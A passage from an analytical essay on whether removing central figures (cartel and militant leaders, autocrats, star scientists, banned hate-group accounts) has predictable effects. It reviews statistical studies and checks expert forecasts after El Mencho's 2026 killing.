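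The Dutch police model comes closer. After central agents are arrested, activity and ties both fall at first and then recover, which is roughly what happened in Italy. But activity rises in other runs of the same model, so it would also have been compatible with a very different outcome. Wiretaps are also a poor way to detect a group that has become more active and less visible, because investigators can't easily tell business they no longer overhear from business that has stopped. Berlusconi thought the police had probably identified most of the new recruits, because the number of tapped lines kept growing and members rarely mentioned a conversation the police had not already intercepted. However, she could not rule out that the police missed some trafficking.

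It is also uncertain how much of the change the arrest caused. Police were seizing drugs throughout the investigation, and an earlier Canadian case suggests that seizures alone can have similar effects. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, studied traffickers in Montreal during a two-year operation in which police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the end. That network also became less centralised, and the importance of particular people in it changed, although police had removed no one. Morselli and Petit add that this flexibility, which researchers usually treat as a strength, may have contributed to the network's downfall under such close surveillance.

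The timing in the Italian case suggests the same thing. The number of phone calls began to fall in May 2009, a month before N3's arrest. Members had used code words and changed phones from the start, and their precautions did not change noticeably after the arrest. They may have been reacting to the lost shipments as much as to the arrest. By contrast, Berlusconi cites a trafficking network studied by Bright and Delaney that was under continual surveillance but never directly targeted, and it moved towards efficiency over time. The three cases therefore fit the idea that some kind of pressure makes traffickers more cautious, without showing that removing a central person has a distinct effect.

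### Who takes over

Forecasting the path of events would have been harder still. Only 27 of the 63 people on the map before N3's arrest also appear in the following period, alongside 41 who were not on the earlier map. A planner who had studied the first map would therefore have known nothing about three-fifths of the people in the network a few months later. Some of them may have been involved all along without the police noticing, but the planner still would not have known about them.

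Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, went back to the court document and used the dates of 1,344 calls and meetings to track each person's importance over the two years. Sixteen people remained important for most of that time. Twelve of them had only medium status, and they planned and coordinated shipments rather than giving orders. N3's wife and two sons, who had also been active, became less prominent after his arrest. Others became more prominent, including another leading trafficker's nephew, who from October 2009 acted as a go-between for his uncle and a third man.

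A single map of the whole investigation would have hidden these differences. Of the ten people with the most ties overall, six belonged to the stable core, three lost importance over time, and one became important only after the arrest. Catlin and colleagues also tested how their rankings would change if the police had missed some ties, and found that those for the single map stayed fairly stable until about a fifth of the network was altered. But they sorted people into groups using records from the entire two years, which a planner in June 2009 would not have had. They also say they cannot draw a clear causal link between police action and the changes.

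A single case like Cicala can show that a network may survive the loss of its most central member, but not how often this happens. The available cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers learn about these networks from court documents, so they mostly see groups that the police penetrated and prosecuted, and prosecutors choose which conversations go into the documents. Manzi and Calderoni note that most before-and-after studies cover only one disruption, which makes it hard to learn how the severity or timing of arrests matters. In the Naples investigation behind their model, the arrest of eight senior members in 2010 severely disrupted the clan, whereas the Cicala network lost one man and was importing cocaine again within months. The difference might be due to the number of arrests, how the groups worked, or luck, and two cases are too few to tell.

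## Statistical studies of captured and killed leaders

Governments have captured or killed hundreds of leaders of terrorist groups, insurgencies and drug cartels since 1945, and several research teams have compiled these cases into datasets to find out how often a group survives the loss of its central member. Most studies of Mexican cartels find that killings rise after a cartel loses its leader. Studies of militant groups disagree even about whether losing a leader shortens a group's life.

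### Captures and homicides in Mexico

In December 2006 Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, sent soldiers and federal police against the drug cartels. A central part of the campaign was capturing or killing the cartels' leaders, which became known as the kingpin strategy. The national homicide rate fell at first. It began to climb in January 2008, the month security forces first captured the head of a cartel, and by the end of 2010 it was 150% above its level before the campaign.

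Much else was happening in Mexico in those years, so Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, looked at where and when killings rose. They studied the first capture of a senior figure from each of the five cartels or cartel alliances that existed when the campaign began. Two of the men led their organisations, and three were lieutenants who ran a state or region. Lindo and Padilla-Romo ignored later captures because the first might have made them more likely.

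They used death certificates to count homicides in each municipality (a local government area) in each month from 2001 to 2010. In simplified form, their model is

log of homicide rate = effect of a capture + municipality's usual level + national level that month + everything else

The second term removes lasting differences between violent and peaceful places, and the third removes anything that affected the whole country at once. This leaves the change in places linked to the captured man's cartel, compared with the change elsewhere. The method is called difference-in-differences. An effect of c on the log scale means a proportional change of eᶜ − 1, so an estimate of 0.58 is a rise of 79%.

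Homicides rose by 60–80% in the municipality where the leader was captured, and stayed high for at least twelve months. In more distant municipalities where the same cartel operated, the rise was smaller but grew from 7% in the first six months to 18% after a year. Homicides did not clearly change in neighbouring municipalities without the cartel. Lindo and Padilla-Romo attributed about 11,600 homicides to the five captures, or roughly 17% of all homicides from 2007 to 2010.

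Several checks suggest that the captures caused the rise in homicides. Homicides were at their expected level beforehand, the rise was concentrated among working-age men, and domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. But there were only five captures, so the 80% is an average over at most five municipalities where a leader was captured. The timing also differed between cartels. Killings rose immediately in the Juárez cartel's areas and kept rising. In the Gulf cartel's areas they did not rise for about half a year, and in La Familia's the increase seems to have faded.

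Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, studied many more cases, the 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. They also used a different comparison. For each affected municipality they built a synthetic control, a mixture of unaffected municipalities weighted so that its homicides matched those of the real municipality in each of the six months before the removal and each of the five years before that. Official counts of drug-related deaths began only in December 2006, so they used homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for killings between cartels.

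In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of young men were 31% higher than before, or 37% higher than in the synthetic control. Homicides among the rest of the population rose by 34%. The affected municipalities averaged about 4.5 homicides of young men a month, so the first two figures mean about one and a half more deaths a month. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened, but it was followed by more cartel killings in neighbouring municipalities that had a port, airport, border crossing or other facility useful to traffickers.

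Even the main estimate is loose. Its published standard error implies a 95% range from about 4% to 66% around the figure of 31%.

The two studies give different answers about how long the violence lasts. Calderón and colleagues found no significant increase after the first six months, though their estimates for the next six months were still increases of 11% and 19%. They had more than a year of later data for only 8 of the 18 leaders, so they could easily have missed a lasting rise. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found a longer effect, but it also includes the consequences of any further captures that the first one led to.

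### Four routes from a capture to violence

Calderón and colleagues suggest four ways in which removing a leader could lead to more killing:

1. Members of the cartel fight over who will succeed him.
2. Rival cartels attack, because a weakened opponent is cheaper to fight.
3. Local cells lose the bosses who kept them in order. Long-distance smuggling needs coordination, so cells that can no longer manage it turn to extortion and kidnapping.
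4. The cartel attacks the state, either as a warning or in the hope that the government will blame a rival.

All four are forms of adaptation, and a planner concerned with more than the total number of deaths would need to know which to expect. The increase in homicides of people outside the group of young men fits the third route. So does a 30–34% rise in such homicides in neighbouring municipalities six to twelve months after a leader's removal. Calderón and colleagues had too little data on attacks against the state to test the fourth.

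*The impact of the kingpin strategy on extortion and kidnapping* (Estévez-Soto and Lecona Esteban, 2025) later tested the third route more directly, using Mexican data from 2011 to 2015. It matched municipalities that had lost a criminal leader with similar ones that had not. Extortion rose significantly within six months of a removal, but kidnapping did not, and neither crime moved to neighbouring municipalities. A forecaster who understood the mechanism and used it to predict a rise in both crimes would have been right only about extortion.

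The way a leader is removed may matter too. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that violence sometimes fell for a short time before rising in the longer term, but only when the government arrested, rather than killed, a mid-level leader. García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, suggests that an arrested leader may keep some influence from prison, which delays the fight over his position. Another possible reason is that leaders who die in raids presumably have more gunmen around them, and their groups might have been more violent afterwards even if the leader had been arrested.

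### Does losing a leader end a militant group?

Research on terrorists and insurgents has focused more on whether the group survives than on homicides. In a 2009 study of 298 leader removals between 1945 and 2004, the political scientist Jenna Jordan found that groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than other groups. Calderón and colleagues summarise her results as showing that removals often prolonged the lives of groups that would otherwise have dissolved. Jordan attributes this endurance partly to bureaucracy, which gives a group rules and a division of labour that do not depend on one person, so a successor can take over a working structure.

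Bryan Price reached the opposite conclusion in 2012, from data on 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008. He used a hazard model, which estimates a group's risk of ending in each period given that it has lasted until then. Groups that had lost a leader had a significantly higher risk of ending, although the difference shrank as groups aged and might disappear for the oldest. Price argued that removing a leader works when the leader is essential to the group and hard to replace, and that leaders of terrorist groups are both.

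Price also criticized Jordan's test, which counted a removal as successful if the group was then inactive for two years. He thought this period was too short to detect a slow decline. But a longer period makes it harder to say what caused the group to end. If a group dissolves nine years after its leader's death, arrests, negotiations and changes of government during those years may also have contributed.

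*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) compares successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, because Johnston thought earlier research had lacked a proper comparison. Insurgencies were more likely to end, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease, after successful attempts than after failed ones.

These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a group of 900 fighters loses its leader and splits into three groups of 300 that fight one another. A researcher who studies survival might record that the original group has ended. One who counts attacks might record an increase, and one who asks whether the government has won would say no. Other scholars have studied the harm to the government's own side. Calderón and colleagues cite an argument by Steven David that Israel's targeted killings provoked retaliation and so increased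 the number of Israelis killed.

The cases also differ, since Jordan and Price mostly studied terrorist groups, many of them small, while Johnston studied armed campaigns against governments. If Price is right about age, removing leaders will look effective in a sample with many young groups and useless in one with many old groups, even if the studies are otherwise the same.

### How the choice of targets distorts the results

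Governments also choose whose leaders to pursue, which confounds these studies and can even make a removal seem to have the opposite of its real effect. Imagine 100 strong groups and 100 weak ones. If nobody interferes, 10% of the strong groups and 50% of the weak ones collapse within two years. Removing a leader adds ten percentage points to either figure. A government that worries most about strong groups removes the leaders of 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones.

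Of the 100 groups that lose a leader, 28 collapse (16 strong and 12 weak). Of the 100 that keep theirs, 42 collapse (2 strong and 40 weak). Losing a leader makes every group more likely to collapse, but a researcher who compared only 28% with 42% would conclude that it helps a group survive. A careful study would adjust for strength, but researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, such as a group's size or age, which is a rough guide to how close the group is to collapse.

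The bias can also make removals look more effective than they are. A group in decline probably has more informers and worse security, which makes its leader easier to catch. If the group collapses soon afterwards, the capture will look like the cause.

In Mexico, selection could make captures look more harmful than they were. Calderón and colleagues note that an internal split or a fight over territory might both help the intelligence services capture a leader and lead to more killings. They cite Poiré and Martínez, who argued that the government tended to intervene where conflicts between cartels were already driving violence up. The best counterargument is that homicides in the affected municipalities had followed the same path as in their synthetic controls until the removal, which makes it unlikely that violence had been building for months. But Calderón and colleagues acknowledge that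 their method cannot account for changes shortly before the removal, such as the arrival of troops. They wanted to compare successful attempts with failed ones, as Johnston did, but had no records of the failures.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo examined military operations separately. Nine major operations covering one or more states did not generally lead to a rise in homicides. Homicides rose dramatically in every municipality that was the target of its own operation, but in some the rise began before the operation and in others afterwards. So the operations probably do not explain the main result, though it is hard to be sure with only five captures.

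### Carrying a forecast from terrorists to traffickers

In a summary of his work for the political science site Good Authority, Phillips argues that removing leaders can work against terrorist groups but tends to backfire against criminal ones. A terrorist group needs momentum and public support, and losing a famous leader can damage both. Cartels depend on customers, who remain after the leader is gone. Someone else can take over the business, or the leader can keep running it from prison. If the cartel breaks up, its fragments fight for the same territory, and if it disappears, other groups move in.

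One of Phillips's examples is the PKK, a Kurdish militant group whose founder, Abdullah Öcalan, Turkey captured in 1999. The group stopped fighting for a time but took up arms again in 2004, so Phillips's distinction describes a tendency at most. The studies behind it also measure different outcomes. If a cartel broke into warring factions after losing its leader, the leader's removal would count as a failure in a study of homicides but might count as a success in a study of how long groups survive. This mismatch could explain some of the apparent difference between terrorists and traffickers.

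A planner who applied Johnston's result for insurgencies to a Mexican cartel would probably predict the wrong direction of change in violence. Price's two conditions (an essential leader who is hard to replace) may be a better guide than whether a group is classed as an insurgency or a cartel. Calderón and colleagues think cartel leaders are usually replaceable, because people join for money and there are many candidates, but they mention that La Familia also relied on indoctrination. Outsiders often learn whether a leader was replaceable only after his removal.

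### The killing of El Mencho

On 22 February 2026, Mexican special forces raided a ranch in Tapalpa, Jalisco, and fatally wounded Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho. He led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, one of the most powerful criminal organisations in the country. Its members responded by blocking roads and burning vehicles and shops in 20 of Mexico's 32 states. The studies were already well known, so the forecasts experts made over the next two weeks test how useful this research is for predicting a single case.

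Most of them expected more violence. The conflict-data organisation ACLED raised concerns about escalation the day after the raid, in *Mexico* (2026). García-Ponce described three scenarios on 3 March. In the first, regional commanders divide up territory and violence stabilises, possibly after a spike. In the second, the cartel breaks into competing factions, which he called the pattern "most consistent with the academic literature". In the third, the government follows up with a sustained campaign against the cartel's finances, commanders and political contacts. He gave no probabilities and listed reasons this case might be different, including the cartel's loose structure of semi-autonomous regional branches.

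Other early assessments were conditional. The New Lines Institute's *With a Kingpin's Death, Mexico Crosses a Cartel Red Line* expected a fairly stable transition if the cartel united behind one successor, and severe conflict if it broke up. The Wilson Center's *The Killing of "El Mencho"* said the central question was which of these would happen. Both assessments were sensible, but a planner would have needed to know which outcome would occur.

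Janes, a defence intelligence company, published the most specific forecast, *Death of CJNG leader very likely to exacerbate violence* (2026), on 23 February. It attached verbal probabilities and rough dates to its predictions, so several of them can be checked. The results in the table come mainly from *Pressure and Adaptation* (Pellegrini, 2026), an article in the journal CTC Sentinel that analyses ACLED's data up to 28 August.

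| Forecast by Janes | Stated likelihood | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated arson attacks continue in at least 15 states over the next four weeks | Very likely | Life returned to normal within days, even in Jalisco |
| Security forces pursue the cartel's regional leaders within six months | Very likely | They arrested two senior figures in April |
| The risk of the cartel fragmenting rises during 2026 | Very likely | No visible split by late August |
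| Other criminal groups launch offensives against the cartel | Likely | Fighting continued in Baja California and Michoacán, but rivals did not move into Jalisco |
| Violence worsens in several states in the long term | Very likely | Too early to judge; lower nationally by late August |

The report of a return to normal comes from Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence*, published on 4 March 2026. The forecast about fragmentation is hard to score, because a risk can rise without the event happening. Janes was clearer about the succession. It named El Mencho's stepson as a contender but judged that he lacked the power to hold the cartel together. By August, *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"* (Sánchez, 2026) was reporting that power had become concentrated in the stepson's hands. One of the two men arrested in April had been another contender,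 so the government's arrests may have made the succession easier.

According to Pellegrini, recorded violence by armed groups, excluding their clashes with state forces, was 19% lower across Mexico in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and 41% lower in Jalisco. Official figures also show a fall in homicides, from an average of 86.9 a day in September 2024 to 43.4 in October 2026, as reported in Crítica's *Homicidos dolosos se redujeron 50 por ciento* (2026). The daily average for January to October was lower than a year earlier in all 32 states, though the national figure had hardly changed since August.

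Anyone who had forecast a large visible rise in violence was therefore wrong, at least for the first eight months. But the killing did not necessarily cause the fall, because homicides had begun to decline well before it, and so had violence in Jalisco. According to Pellegrini, violence there fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, while her national figures rose by about 3%. Relative to the country as a whole, violence in Jalisco fell by about 23% in 2025 and 27% in the first eight months of 2026, so the state was improving almost as fast before El Mencho's death as after it.

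The scholars could also be right about the effect of El Mencho's death, since violence might have fallen further if he had lived. The cartel studies estimate that kind of difference, mainly in the municipality where a leader was captured. State and national totals cannot show what happened in Tapalpa, and one case cannot refute an average effect.

Pellegrini doubts that the lower figures show a weaker cartel. She thinks the cartel faced so little competition in Jalisco that it could make its violence less visible while the security forces were paying attention. Her data also leave out roadblocks and damage to property, which were the cartel's most conspicuous response. Forced disappearances make homicide counts less reliable, because the counts omit victims who are never found. About 128,000 people were missing in Mexico by June 2025.

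Different measures of violence can move in opposite directions. In the small state of Morelos, armed-group violence rose by nearly 78% in Pellegrini's data, while the official homicide average fell. Both may be accurate, because Pellegrini's data count events reported in the press and other open sources, while the official figures count deaths. Two forecasters who made opposite predictions about violence there could therefore each claim to have been right.

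Events in Morelos also complicate the idea that removing lower-ranking leaders is safer. In 2025 the authorities arrested members of an extortion network in the municipality of Yautepec and a local gang leader in Cuautla. In the first eight months of 2026, Yautepec recorded nearly twice as much violence as in all of 2025, and Cuautla five times as much. In the city of Culiacán, by contrast, observers credited a further drop in violence to the killing of a local commander in July 2026. Pellegrini did not test whether any of these operations caused the changes that followed.

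The cartel seems to have stayed together. Corona (2026), in *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*, reports that the security minister said in June that its regional leaderships remained in place. Alcántara Contreras (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?*, describes an American report that also concluded the cartel had avoided an internal split. But Ferri (2026), in *Six months without El Mencho in Mexico*, still considered its reorganisation an open question at the end of August, and some past cartel wars took time to develop.

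In the rival Sinaloa cartel, by contrast, two factions went to war after American authorities arrested its co-founder Ismael Zambada in July 2024. Recorded violence in the state of Sinaloa doubled to 116 events in the third quarter of that year and reached 330 in the fourth. The Sinaloa cartel and El Mencho's were both large Mexican cartels that lost famous leaders within two years of each other, so a forecast based only on the type of group would have been the same for both. The outcomes may have differed because of how the leaders were removed. A leader of one Sinaloa faction had betrayed Zambada, so a split in the cartel helped cause both his arrest and the war that followed. Published accounts of El Mencho's death credit American intelligence and give betrayal no such role.

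Explanations of why the Jalisco cartel held together are not very consistent with each other. García-Ponce thought its decentralised structure might help stabilise it, since regional commanders were used to running their own territories. Pellegrini credits its coherence and its dominance in Jalisco. A forecaster could also have used the decentralised structure to predict that the regional commanders would split, as Good Authority did when it warned that many of them could try to take the top position.

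Forecasts about drug trafficking were more consistent. Good Authority cited research by Charles Brockett on Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, where trafficking had stayed stable or recovered after large organisations lost their leaders and broke up. Durán-Martínez, in *Violent aftermath of Mexico's 'El Mencho' killing follows pattern*, expected the effect on illicit flows to be "at best, meager". Homicide counts cannot confirm this forecast, and drug seizures would be as ambiguous as they were after Operation Venetic. But Alcántara Contreras (2026), in *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG*, reported in November that the cartel was still operating in Guerrero state and seeking alliances with local groups there.

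### Which grade of forecast the studies support

For Mexican cartels, the studies support predicting only whether homicides near the place where a top leader was captured or killed will be higher or lower than they would otherwise have been. For militant groups, even the direction of the effect depends on whether the forecast is about survival, attacks or victory, and on how old and well organised the group is.

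For the cartels, the average effect can be forecast only roughly. The best estimates for the first six months range from about 30% to 80%, and all come from one country during one president's campaign. They would have been a poor guide to what happened in Jalisco in 2026, where a different government was using different methods and violence was already falling.

A planner cannot use any of these studies to predict who will take over, whether the cartel will split, or which rival will attack and when. A study of the following year's homicides can also miss consequences that appear later or take an unexpected form. The Jalisco cartel, for example, formed in 2010 after Mexican security forces killed a leader of the Sinaloa cartel.

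## Removals with a fair comparison: failed assassinations, sudden deaths and account bans

Governments choose which militant and cartel leaders to pursue, and that choice biases studies of what happens after a leader is removed. Natural experiments largely avoid this bias because they use cases where chance determined whether a leader died, such as when a bomb went off too late or a president had a heart attack.

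Failed assassinations, sudden deaths and account bans provide the cleanest available evidence on whether one person matters. One person often does, but the effects vary widely, and some appear among people who had no tie to the person removed.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler left. The timing had nothing to do with German politics. Countries where an assassin narrowly fails should resemble countries where one succeeds, because in both someone was willing to kill the leader and got close. Johnston used the same reasoning when he compared successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders.

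In their 2009 study *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate heads of state. They collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Their main comparison uses only attempts in which the attacker used a weapon, since a plot that the police discover early may differ from one that reaches its target.

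Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures, and the effects lasted at least ten years. Assassinating a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions. Assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they hastened the end of large ones.

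Thirteen points is about one extra transition for every eight autocrats killed, so most of the killings did not bring about democracy. The estimate is also based on few cases. Even if all 59 leaders killed had been autocrats, there would have been only about eight extra transitions.

Comparing successful attempts with failed ones does not show exactly how killing a leader differs from leaving the leader alone, because a leader who survives an attempt may respond by jailing opponents. A planner's forecast, made before the attempt, would also have to include the consequences of failure, since about four in five attempts failed.

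### Leaders who died in office

Natural deaths allow a comparison that doesn't involve an assassin. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. For each country, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

On average, annual growth changed by −0.10 percentage points, which is almost nothing. Someone who stopped there might conclude that leaders do not matter. But if some deaths raise growth and others lower it, the average can be zero even when every leader matters a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. In their model,

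variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in a country's growth, T is the number of years in each period (five), and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. θ is the change in growth from having a leader who is one standard deviation better. The first term is the noise that would be there whoever was in charge. The second term is zero if leaders make no difference.

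The actual variance was 31% higher than noise alone would produce. If successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders chosen at random, this implies that θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect for one person. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death in 1986. This contrast could be a coincidence, and in many of the 57 cases growth hardly changed.

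Several checks support the main result. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and the unusual changes disappeared when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier.

As in the assassination study, the effect came from autocrats, for whom θ was about 2.1 points. It was largest in countries with no political parties or legislature to restrain the leader. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Inflation also changed significantly after autocrats died, which suggests that they affected the economy partly through monetary policy. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in war, but wars are rare enough that 57 deaths might not reveal an effect.

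A planner could use these results to forecast that an unconstrained autocrat's death will probably matter more than a prime minister's. The results are much less useful for forecasting whether growth will rise or fall. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after the deaths of autocrats and fell by 0.5 after the deaths of democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted the direction.

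Perhaps a planner with more information about a particular leader could do better. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth. They found few statistically significant contributions and concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth. They used existing growth records, whereas a planner would also have to predict how good the successor would be.

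### Colleagues and rivals of star scientists

Colleagues rely on a leading scientist for ideas and help, so her position is more like Maria's than a president's is. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 of the stars' coauthors and matched nearly all of them with scientists who were at a similar career stage, had published at a similar rate, and had coauthored with a star who had not died.

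After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, with papers in more influential journals counted more heavily. The fall kept growing, became statistically significant three to four years after the death, and showed no sign of reversing. Unfinished joint projects do not fully explain it, because an average of nine years had passed since a coauthor last published with the star, and output fell by 5% even when papers they had written together were excluded. When the researchers assigned invented dates of death to living stars, the effect on coauthors was close to zero.

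A star's centrality did not reliably predict how much output the coauthors lost. Coauthors of the quarter of stars with the highest betweenness lost about 3% more than coauthors of other stars, but the 95% range runs from 11% more to 6% less, so the study did not find an effect of centrality but cannot rule out a moderate one. Overlap in research topics seems to have mattered more. Output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6% for the rest, although this difference is only just statistically significant. A map of who had worked with whom would not have shown a planner this overlap.

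So far, the evidence fits the planner's assumption that losing a central person weakens the people around her. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked beyond those people to the subfields in which stars had worked. Its title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 stars who died, some suddenly and some after a long illness. Software that groups papers by content identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been active. The researchers compared these with 31,142 subfields of living stars, leaving out papers by the stars themselves.

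The table combines the two studies. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show how uncertain each average is. Individual coauthors and subfields would vary much more than these ranges suggest.

| What the study measured after a star's death | Average change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Coauthors' output, all papers | −8% | −13% to −4% |
| Coauthors' output, papers written without the star | −5% | −10% to −1% |
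| Papers in the star's subfields by former coauthors | −21% | −29% to −11% |
| Papers in the star's subfields by everyone else | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| All papers in the star's subfields | +5% | −1% to +11% |

Former coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so when they published 21% fewer papers there, a subfield lost about 2% of its papers. Everyone else published 9% more, which added nearly 8%. The net gain was small and may have been zero.

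The increase came from people who had never published with the star. According to Azoulay and colleagues, most were newcomers from other fields rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier research. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38% (95% range: 17% to 61%), while the number of little-cited papers did not.

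Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own subfield. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. But there is some evidence that fewer outsiders entered when the star's former collaborators had control over grants or journals, or formed a tight-knit group. To predict how a particular subfield would respond, a planner would have to understand the star's collaborators as well as the star.

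A model that deletes the star scientist from a map of her coauthors can forecast only losses, because most of the newcomers would not be on the map and the model has no rule by which one person's absence attracts others. A planner who hoped to hold back a line of research by removing its leading scientist could therefore have predicted the effect on her coauthors correctly but misjudged the effect on the research. The "right" person to remove is also harder to identify, because an eminent scientist can support her collaborators while deterring everybody else.

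### Bans on social media

Social media companies choose whom to ban, whereas nobody chose which presidents or scientists would die. This makes a fair comparison harder, but it brings the case closer to a real intervention against particular people. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed leading members of hate organisations. Each time, the company removed several hundred people at once, so that no leaders would remain to help the others regroup.

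The study followed the removed members' audiences, meaning people who had recently interacted with those members or seen more than four of their posts. It used daily records for 26,359 of these people over 44 days. The six removals happened on different dates, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences that had just lost their leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. They say the timing depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on what the audiences were doing.

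Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts or comments a day, as judged by Facebook's automatic classifier. Afterwards they saw almost 10% fewer, a drop of nearly 0.5 a day. The decrease was statistically significant, and the loss of the banned members' own posts did not fully explain it. Audience members also interacted less with one another. The effect on what they wrote was weaker. They produced slightly less hateful content, but they posted less of everything, and the hateful share did not change.

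The average combined two opposite reactions. After the ban, people who had seen least of the organisation's content saw and produced less hateful material, while the quarter who had seen most of it saw and produced more. Thomas and Wahedi had expected the bans to affect these close followers least, but had not predicted an effect in the opposite direction. Within about two months, the close followers were also seeing less hateful content than they would have without the ban, so a correct forecast for them would have had to get the timing right as well as the direction.

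The evidence is weaker than a sample of 26,359 people might suggest, because there were only six removals and everyone in an audience experienced the same one. The George Floyd protests also began during the study, and views of hateful content rose sharply. The comparison accounts for this only if the protests affected all six audiences in much the same way. One of the alternative statistical methods did not reproduce the backlash among close followers, but the others did.

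Facebook's records also cover only activity on Facebook. A follower who moved to another site and read more hateful material there would appear in the data as an improvement. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) tracked some of this movement by matching 15 million posts on Gettr, a smaller social network, with 12 million on Twitter. People banned from Twitter were more likely to keep using Gettr than people who still had accounts on both, though the two groups posted similar things.

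The response to a removal can be large enough to cancel its intended effect. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the social network Parler went offline for more than six weeks. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used records of 112,705 people's online activity, adjusted to represent American users. They found that other fringe networks such as Gab and Rumble grew, and that total activity on fringe social media rose while Parler was down. A study of Parler alone would have missed this and recorded a fall to zero. However, losing a whole platform might push people elsewhere more strongly than losing some leaders would.

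The kind of community also seems to matter. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that conspiracy communities withstand bans better. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds no consensus on whether bans work, partly because banned users may move to less regulated sites and meet more radical content there. Some of the disagreement probably comes from which platforms researchers study. Like the study of star scientists' coauthors, a study of one platform can measure a real loss and miss a gain elsewhere.

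### From a good average to a single forecast

Suppose researchers had studied 1,000 leaders' deaths instead of 57, and had found that annual growth rose afterwards by an average of one percentage point. The true average was close to zero, so this is a kinder world for the planner. The spread can come from Jones and Olken's data. Annual growth in their countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so noise alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of

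√(2 × 6² / 5) ≈ 3.8 points

Adding 31% to the variance, to include the effect of changing leaders, raises this to about 4.3 points.

With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the average would be 4.3/√1,000, or about 0.14 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would be 0.7 to 1.3 points. That would be an excellent estimate by the standards of social science, and the average effect would almost certainly be positive.

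A planner might use this average to forecast the change in growth in one country. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a single case is 1 ± 8.5 points, from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 9.5. A forecast that growth will rise would be right 59% of the time. Studying a million deaths would make the average more precise but leave the 59% unchanged, because the uncertainty comes from differences between cases.

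This spread includes noise as well as the counterfactual effect of changing the leader, which is all that matters to the planner. The effect alone varies less, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. But even if it averaged a gain of one point, replacing the leader would reduce growth in nearly a third of countries. The planner would also struggle to tell which ones, even afterwards, because the noise would hide the effect.

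Better knowledge of the individuals would help only slightly. In this example, differences between leaders account for 24% of the variance (0.31/1.31), so a planner who knew exactly how good both the old and new leaders were for growth would narrow the 95% range for the outcome from about 17 points to 15. The range would be narrower in countries where growth is steadier than in this sample.

An average is still useful to someone who will act many times and cares about the total. A health agency that runs the same programme in 1,000 villages can expect good and bad luck mostly to cancel out, but a planner who removes one leader gets only one outcome, which may be far from the average.

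## Forecasts recorded before a leader was removed: Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Averages over many leaders are a poor guide to a single removal, but governments also have analysts who study one country for years. These analysts learn its institutions, its rivalries and the people likely to compete for power. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. On 28 February, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In both cases officials had already written down what they expected to follow, so several of their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

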